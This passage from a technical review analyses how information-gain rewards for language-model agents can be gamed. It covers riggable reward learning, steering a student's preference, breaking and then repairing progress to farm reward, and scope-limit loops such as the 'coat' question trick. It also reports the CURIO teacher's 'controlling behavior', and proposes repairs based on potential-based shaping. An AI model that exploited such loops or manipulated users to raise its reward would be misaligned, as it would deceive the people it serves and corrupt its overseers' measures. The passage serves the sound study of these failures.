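The last two columns differ only in the reward, since both proposers started from the same prepared chains of documents. The new reward therefore removed most of the shortcuts. But the audit tested only for the four kinds of shortcut that the reward already subtracts, so it could not reveal any other kind.

Without a comparison that accounts for an important shortcut, an information reward can lead to a less accurate solver than the cruder reward it replaces. The solver's average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 37.5% with the full reward. It fell to 31.6% without the starting-passage comparison, 32.1% without the individual passages and 33.0% without the no-passage comparison. All three are below the 34.3% for the difficulty reward with the same chains.

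Freezing the scorer seemed to help CIGAsk, but it can also give a model more time to learn the scorer's weaknesses. Dr. Free freezes its scorer during each round of training and then replaces it with the latest solver. When Qian and colleagues kept the original scorer for a second round, the solver's training reward was higher than with an updated scorer, but its score on held-out questions dropped from 0.363 to 0.243. With the updated scorer, the held-out score barely changed, from 0.378 to 0.373. Qian and colleagues suggest that the proposer had learned to write questions that suited the original scorer but were too easy to teach the solver much.

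### Changing the target

In all these cases, the target stayed the same and the problem was how the agent earned credit for it. An agent could also change the target, like the one that talks a traveller into the 9 a.m. flight. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses a related problem, in which an agent learns what to maximise while it is already acting.

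They call this learning riggable if the agent can choose actions that push the expected result in a particular direction. They call it influenceable if the result depends on more than facts about the environment that are outside the agent's control. In learning that is not influenceable, the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. If $R$ is what the agent should maximise, $\mu$ is a possible environment and $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, then

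$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The history $h$ changes the agent's belief about which environment it is in, but it doesn't change which $R$ is right in that environment.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine earns 1. How much control the child has depends on what the parents would say:

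| Parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and both careers are equally likely | None | Neither riggable nor influenceable |
| Each answer is independent, and both careers are equally likely | Changes the career if the parents disagree, but favours neither career on average | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

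Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of this example, in which each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In the riggable case, the agent learned to visit the mother before going to the money, although her answer was predictable. It earned 9.5, while going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. In another version, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent avoided asking them, because without an answer it could go to the money and still count banking as half right. By this calculation, it expected a reward of 4.9. Judged by the career its parents would have named, it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

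These agents had no information reward, so what follows is a prediction about agents that do. An agent rewarded for information gain has no reason to prefer banking or medicine, but it is rewarded for becoming certain. Suppose a careers program talks to a student who is equally likely to want either job. The program flips a coin and persuades the student to want whichever job comes up. Each job is still equally likely beforehand, so the process isn't riggable. Yet the program ends every conversation certain of what the student now wants, and earns 1 bit for it. Checking that no career is favoured on average would not detect this. Preventing it requires a target that the program can't influence.

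The agent might also tell the user what to say. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. Because the algorithm benefits when the user enters the right one, it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

Their remedy is to define the right answer by what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default is to ask the mother, so the right career is the one she would name if asked, whatever the agent does. For the careers program, the target could be the job the student would have chosen if the program had said nothing. Persuading the student would then earn no reward, because the program would learn nothing about that choice from the student's new preference.

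This target is hard to use, since nobody can observe what the student would have chosen. It would also ignore a student who changed their mind for good reasons, such as learning what the job involves. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar conflict, in that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Tests with simulated users whose goals are fixed can't show whether an agent would learn to manipulate real people.

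### Actions nobody requested

An agent could also earn an information reward for searches, suggestions and tool calls that nobody asked for. The closest evidence is Kong and colleagues' comparison of good and meaningless actions, but they didn't label whether the user had permitted each action, so the comparison can't show whether the reward encourages unrequested calls.

In one successful run, a customer's mobile data isn't working. The agent checks airplane mode, the network preference, the data switch and the data saver, correcting the settings as it goes, and finishes with a speed test. Changing a setting and seeing what happens is a sensible way to find a fault, and this customer wanted a repair. But an agent would earn the same reward for changing the settings of a customer who had only asked a question about their bill, if the results affected its next action just as much.

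*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* warns that someone could also steer an agent trained to ask questions into collecting personal information that the task doesn't require. The researchers did not observe their agent doing this. Their reward for asking questions counts only details needed for the answer, which reduces the incentive to collect anything else. They still recommend limiting what a deployed model may ask for, auditing questions on sensitive subjects and giving users a clear way to decline.

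## Can the reward be designed so that exploiting it gains nothing?

A designer can define the reward so that losing information and then regaining it earns nothing overall. The usual method is potential-based shaping, which researchers developed for robots and simple games. It rules out one large class of exploits, but only under conditions that information-gain rewards often don't meet.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

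Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it was rewarded on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and not penalised on the rest.

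*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper that solved this problem, illustrates it with a row of four positions leading to a goal. The move into the goal earns 100, and every other move earns −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move to the right. Moving right and then back left now earns $(-1+3) + (-1) = 1$, so an agent that shuttles back and forth forever earns more than one that reaches the goal.

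The solution, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, is to give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to reward the change:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example without discounting, the four positions could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move to the right still gains 3, but a move to the left now loses 3. The round trip earns −2, the same as with no shaping.

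Over an episode of $N$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the last potential is zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

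*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, though a bad potential can still slow the agent down. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why. For several standard algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts from different estimates of how good each action is. The potential therefore acts as a hint about what to try first, which experience can correct if it is wrong.

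### Potentials over beliefs

When the agent can't observe the full state, the potential can depend on its belief about the state. Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, proposed this for agents that plan a few steps ahead, with the agent's certainty as one possible potential. They tested it on a grid with rocks of unknown quality. Sampling a good rock earned 10, sampling a bad one lost 10, and leaving the grid earned 10. Agents with short plans tended to leave early, because the reward for leaving was certain. A potential that favoured becoming certain about all the rocks before leaving led to much higher task rewards. The potential could change behaviour because an agent that plans only three steps ahead, for example, leaves out the later steps that would cancel the potential it has gained.

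Rewards for a rise in the log-probability of the correct answer have the same form if there is no discounting. Dou uses such a difference in CIGPO, for example. If $b_t(g^*)$ is the scorer's probability for the truth after turn $t$, the rewards for $T$ turns add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log_2 b_t(g^*) - \log_2 b_{t-1}(g^*)\big] = \log_2 b_T(g^*) - \log_2 b_0(g^*)$$

Suppose the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then returns to 0.5. The agent loses 1 bit and regains it, so it earns nothing from the loop.

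A reward for the drop in entropy cancels in the same way, but a reward for the KL divergence doesn't. When the noisy sensor from the earlier example shows a 1 and then a 0, the two KL rewards add up to 1.27 bits, even though the agent's belief ends where it started.

But no potential can make an agent respect a traveller's privacy. If the last potential is zero, reading the mail and asking about the flight earn the same total information reward. The information reward then no longer favours reading the mail, but the task reward still does.

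### What breaks the cancellation

Most information-gain rewards for language-model agents do not set the final potential to zero, so the agent keeps the information reward it has accumulated by the end. Suppose an agent can finish a task immediately for a task reward of 1. One more question would raise the scorer's probability of the user's goal from 0.5 to 1 without improving the result, and the penalty for asking is 0.2. If each bit earns 1, asking earns a total of $1 - 0.2 + 1 = 1.8$, which is more than the 1 for finishing immediately, so the agent asks.

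The remedy, which Marek Grześ published in 2017, is to count the potential as zero once the episode ends. In this example the potential is $\log_2 0.5 = -1$ before the question and 0 after it. An agent that doesn't ask now gets $0 - (-1) = 1$ at the last step, for a total of 2. An agent that asks gets its 1 bit from the question and nothing at the last step, for a total of 1.8 as before. Finishing immediately is therefore better by 0.2, the penalty for asking. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains the problem and the remedy, but leaves the final potentials in place to get a stronger effect on learning speed.

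*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that the discount factor in the shaping reward must match the one in the return. If the agent discounts each turn by 0.9 but the reward is a plain difference, a rise of 1 bit followed by a fall of 1 bit earns $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ bits.

Rewarding gains without penalising losses recreates the bicycle's problem, and limiting the size of the penalty can do the same. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward for progress through the conditions that a task requires, in which no single loss can reduce the reward by more than 0.3. An agent that breaks the first of three linked conditions loses 0.3, then regains 0.6 in several smaller steps as it repairs the chain, for a net gain of 0.3. The researchers did not see agents exploit this. Losses were rare, at 0.4% of turns in household tasks and 3.3–5% in a simulated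 shop.

Other agents earned rewards only for progress. Rewarded events per episode rose from 8.6 in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. Exploiting the reward would produce this pattern, but the counts don't show whether these agents broke things in order to repair them.

Normalising rewards separately at each turn can also stop losses and gains from cancelling. A2TGPO normalises this way, as does *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025), which rewards an agent for adding relevant facts to its memory. Suppose the agent loses 1 bit at turn 2 and regains it at turn 3, and the group's average reward at both turns is zero. If the standard deviation is 2 at turn 2 and 0.5 at turn 3, the normalised rewards are −0.5 and 2, so the agent earns 1.5 for no net gain in information. Dividing every turn's reward by the same number, as IGPO does, avoids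 this. But IGPO also subtracts a common average from each turn's reward, and if that average is negative, a turn that gains no information gets a positive score.

### The loop that a scope limit creates

A scope limit also leaves some losses out of the sum. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in the scorer's log-probability for the truth at turn $t$, and let $S$ be the set of turns that can earn the reward. Then

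$$\sum_{t \in S}\Delta_t = \log_2\frac{b_T(g^*)}{b_0(g^*)} - \sum_{t \notin S}\Delta_t$$

so anything the scorer loses on the other turns becomes extra reward for the agent.

Suppose the shop's assistant can earn the reward only by asking questions, and the scorer assigns a probability of 0.5 to the shirt, which is the item the customer means. The assistant writes "I'll look into the coat", and the shirt's probability falls to 0.25. The message isn't a question, so the assistant loses no reward. It then asks whether the customer mentioned the coat. The customer says no, and the probability returns to 0.5. The question earns $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit. Five such rounds earn 5 bits, although the probability is still 0.5 at the end. A penalty for each question prevents this only if it exceeds the weighted reward for 1 bit.

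The formula predicts the loop, but none of the training runs described so far shows an agent learning it.

The same loop can occur within a single turn. CIGAsk keeps the agent's question in both of the conversations it compares, so that a lucky guess in the question earns no credit. But a wrong guess could lower the probability the reward is measured from, and the user's reply would then earn credit for restoring it.

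An ideal Bayesian scorer would not allow the agent to profit from this on average, as long as the target is fixed and the agent knows nothing that the scorer doesn't. Suppose the customer is equally likely to mean the shirt or the coat, and the assistant looks at a record that points to the right one 75% of the time. Looking earns no reward. The scorer's probability for the truth rises to 0.75 in three cases out of four and falls to 0.25 in the fourth, so the average change is

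$$0.75\,\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25\,\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.5} = 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

This average is the mutual information between the record and the order, which is never negative. Bad luck can cause a drop to 0.25, but the agent can't choose an action that causes such drops on average. Therefore, its expected reward from questions can't exceed its initial uncertainty, however long it talks.

The scope limit still distorts what an ideal agent does, because looking something up before asking the customer reduces the information reward. A question that settles which order the customer means earns the assistant 1 bit if it asks immediately, but only 0.81 bits on average if it checks the record first.

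A language model's probabilities don't necessarily follow Bayes' rule. They may shift when the agent repeats a wrong guess or adds irrelevant text. If some phrase reliably lowers the scorer's probability for the truth, an agent that trains against that scorer for long enough could learn to use that phrase.

### Rewarding only new highs

One possible repair is to reward a question only if it raises the scorer's belief above its highest earlier level. With $\Phi_t = \log_2 b_t(g^*)$ and $M_{t-1}$ as the highest potential before turn $t$, including turns that can't earn the reward, this is

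$$r_t = \max(0,\ \Phi_t - M_{t-1})$$

In the loop above, the probability falls to 0.25 and returns to 0.5, which is no higher than before, so the question earns nothing. The total reward is also limited to 2 bits when there are four equally likely orders, because the probability can't rise above 1.

The rule has drawbacks. If a misleading record lowers the scorer's probability, the question that corrects the mistake earns nothing. If the agent raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 with a confident guess, it earns 0.68 bits and keeps them even if the probability later falls. The rule can still change which policy is best, because the agent keeps its reward when the conversation ends. The formula implies that the rule would limit how much an agent can gain from loops, but this too needs testing with language-model agents.

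### Changes in belief compared with levels of accuracy

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these choices using a method called CURIO. One language model played a teacher, and another played a student who preferred to learn through either stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, a frozen 7-billion-parameter model estimated which style the student preferred. The teacher earned a reward based on this estimate, plus a task reward that did not depend on the student's preference.

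Some rewards measured the change in the estimate since the previous turn, and others measured its level. They also differed in whether they were grounded, meaning that they compared the estimate with the student's true preference. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred each agent's conversation to that of an agent trained only on the task reward:

| Reward | Better adapted: all students | Prefers stories | Prefers hands-on | Better conversation |
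|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability of the truth | 75.25 | 94 | 56.5 | 40.25 |
| Rise in its log-probability | 74 | 94.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| Level of its probability | 63 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| KL divergence (ungrounded) | 74 | 66.5 | 81.5 | 33 |
| Low entropy (ungrounded) | 48.25 | 0.5 | 96 | 64.75 |

Rewarding changes in belief instead of the level of accuracy removed the incentive to prolong conversations, but it didn't reliably make them better. The agent rewarded for the level learned to keep talking because, once the estimate was accurate, every further turn earned the reward again. An agent rewarded for the rise in log-probability had nothing more to gain at that point, and its conversations stayed shorter. The judge preferred it to the level-rewarded agent in 81.25% of direct comparisons of conversation quality. An agent rewarded for the rise in plain probability won only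 54.5% of comparisons with the level-rewarded agent on quality and 50.25% on adaptation.

The entropy reward failed in a more worrying way. It made the teacher very good with hands-on students but almost always worse with those who preferred stories. In one conversation, the student said "I love stories and games." The teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning too, and the student soon agreed that doing things was the best way to learn. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", and explain that the teacher was trying to make the model that estimated the student's preference classify the student as one particular type. The teacher earned just as much reward when that model became certain of the wrong type.

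The judge of conversation quality had no access to the student's preference, and it gave this agent the highest score against the baseline. A measure that doesn't account for what the user wanted can therefore make such steering look like an improvement. A grounded reward penalises a teacher for making the wrong preference look likely, but the designer has to know the true preference.

Wan and colleagues cite the theorem that shaping over beliefs leaves the best policy unchanged. Their rewards don't strictly meet its conditions, because conversations end with a non-zero potential. If the theorem had applied and training had run to the end, the teacher would have had no lasting incentive to adapt beyond what the task reward encouraged, and the task reward ignored the student's preference. The theorem's guarantee is therefore a disadvantage if the designer wants the information reward to change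 the best policy.

### Taking the reward back later

Curiosity bonuses usually aren't changes in a potential. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) converts them into that form with a method called Generalized Reward Matching. The agent gets its bonus as usual, and the method subtracts the same amount, adjusted for discounting, at a later step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of five steps, a bonus of 1 at step 3 leads to a deduction of $1/0.9^5 \approx 1.69$ at step 8. Discounted back to step 3, the deduction is worth exactly 1, so it cancels the bonus.

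The method must subtract each bonus exactly once, and never before the agent has earned it. The bonus must not depend on the agent's future actions. If the method subtracts each bonus immediately, the bonuses have no effect. A longer delay lets the agent follow the bonuses for a while before it learns that they bring no overall gain. In two small test environments, the method prevented agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes made training faster.

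Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, examined how intrinsic rewards change agents' behavior. They trained agents ten times with each reward on each of five maps from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The intrinsic rewards were a count-based bonus, a bonus for varied actions (policy entropy), and the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues. They tested each bonus with and without reward matching.

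They then compared where each trained agent spent its time with where an agent trained only on the task reward did. A divergence of 0 means the same distribution over positions, and 2 means no overlap. The first number in each cell is without matching and the second is with it:

| Intrinsic reward | Small locked-door map | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
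| Varied actions | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

Matching reduced the divergence in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the best policy, not the one an agent has when training stops. A higher divergence isn't always bad, because the agents trained only on the task reward often took poor routes. In the empty room, for example, some of the agents that diverged most from them took better routes.

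Matching helped most clearly with the varied-actions bonus on the map with red and blue doors. Without matching, the agent appeared to ignore the blue door, which it had to open to succeed. With matching, it learned to open both, though its movements were erratic. In the four rooms, most intrinsic rewards lowered the task reward, probably by distracting agents from the goal, and matching helped with some of them. On the hardest map, a larger version of the one with the locked door, only agents with the count-based bonus learned the task. They succeeded in four of ten runs without matching and six with it. But on the map with two doors, matching reduced the same bonus's success from ten runs to seven.

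Reward matching did worse in a long game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents need an intrinsic reward to find any task reward consistently. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025), neither reward matching nor two related methods did better than random network distillation alone. One of these methods subtracts all the bonuses at the end of the episode. That is difficult in a long game, probably because the deductions become so large. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a deduction of about 23,000.

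Their replacement changes the intrinsic reward only when it would make a worse action look best or a best action look worse. The agent can then keep some intrinsic reward without changing the best policy, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* this did better than the unmodified bonus. However, the guarantee assumes that the agent knows the true value of each action, which neural networks have to estimate in practice.

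### Treating learning as a planning problem

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends the guarantee by making the state include everything the agent has seen during training. Each action then changes both the agent's situation and its knowledge, so deciding what to explore becomes an ordinary planning problem. The paper's example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. It can eat there, or it can use energy to reach a nearby bush that is a better source of food 10% of the time. The trip is worthwhile only if what the caterpillar might find would improve its later meals enough to make up for the energy spent.

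A potential can depend on this enlarged state, for instance on how much the agent has learned. Lidayan and colleagues prove that such a potential never changes which learning algorithm is best. They tested this by training agents to learn quickly, within ten pulls, which of two slot machines paid 90% of the time and which paid 10%. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever machine paid first. With this shaping, agents found the best strategy sooner. When the researchers used the number itself as a reward, agents kept pulling the machine that had paid first, even if it was the worse one.

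Their second theorem applies to ordinary training, in which the agent learns a policy for one environment. It assumes that the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit, so the agent must eventually reach a point after which no policy can raise the potential by more than some small amount $\epsilon$. From then on, the policy that earns the most shaped reward also earns a task reward within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The theorem doesn't predict how much training this takes.

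For example, an agent might face 100 levers, only one of which earns a reward. If the potential is the number of different levers it has tried, the agent explores more at first, but once it has tried them all, it gains nothing by returning to the unrewarded ones. In Lidayan and colleagues' test, this agent settled on the rewarded lever, while an agent with a bonus for varied pulls kept alternating between that lever and others.

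They also tested a potential based on a record high, the greatest distance from the bottom so far in training, using the car that has to rock its way out of a valley. Rewarding the car's current distance from the bottom taught it to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Ordinary potential-based shaping with the same distance removed this exploit but didn't speed up learning. The record-high potential, smoothed over time, helped the car reach the goal sooner without teaching it to avoid the goal.

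Lidayan and colleagues say the second theorem applies to information gain. It does on average in a fixed environment, but a contradictory observation can make a belief less certain, so a potential that never falls would have to use the highest certainty reached so far. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that asks each new customer what they want. The agent's uncertainty returns with every customer, so the potential drops at the start of each conversation and it can earn the reward again.

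For such an agent, setting the potential to zero at the end of each conversation is the better fix. Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling information rewards at the end of an episode because what the agent has learned about its environment is still useful in the next one. That objection is weaker when the agent has learned which of four orders a customer wanted to cancel, because that information is of little use with the next customer.
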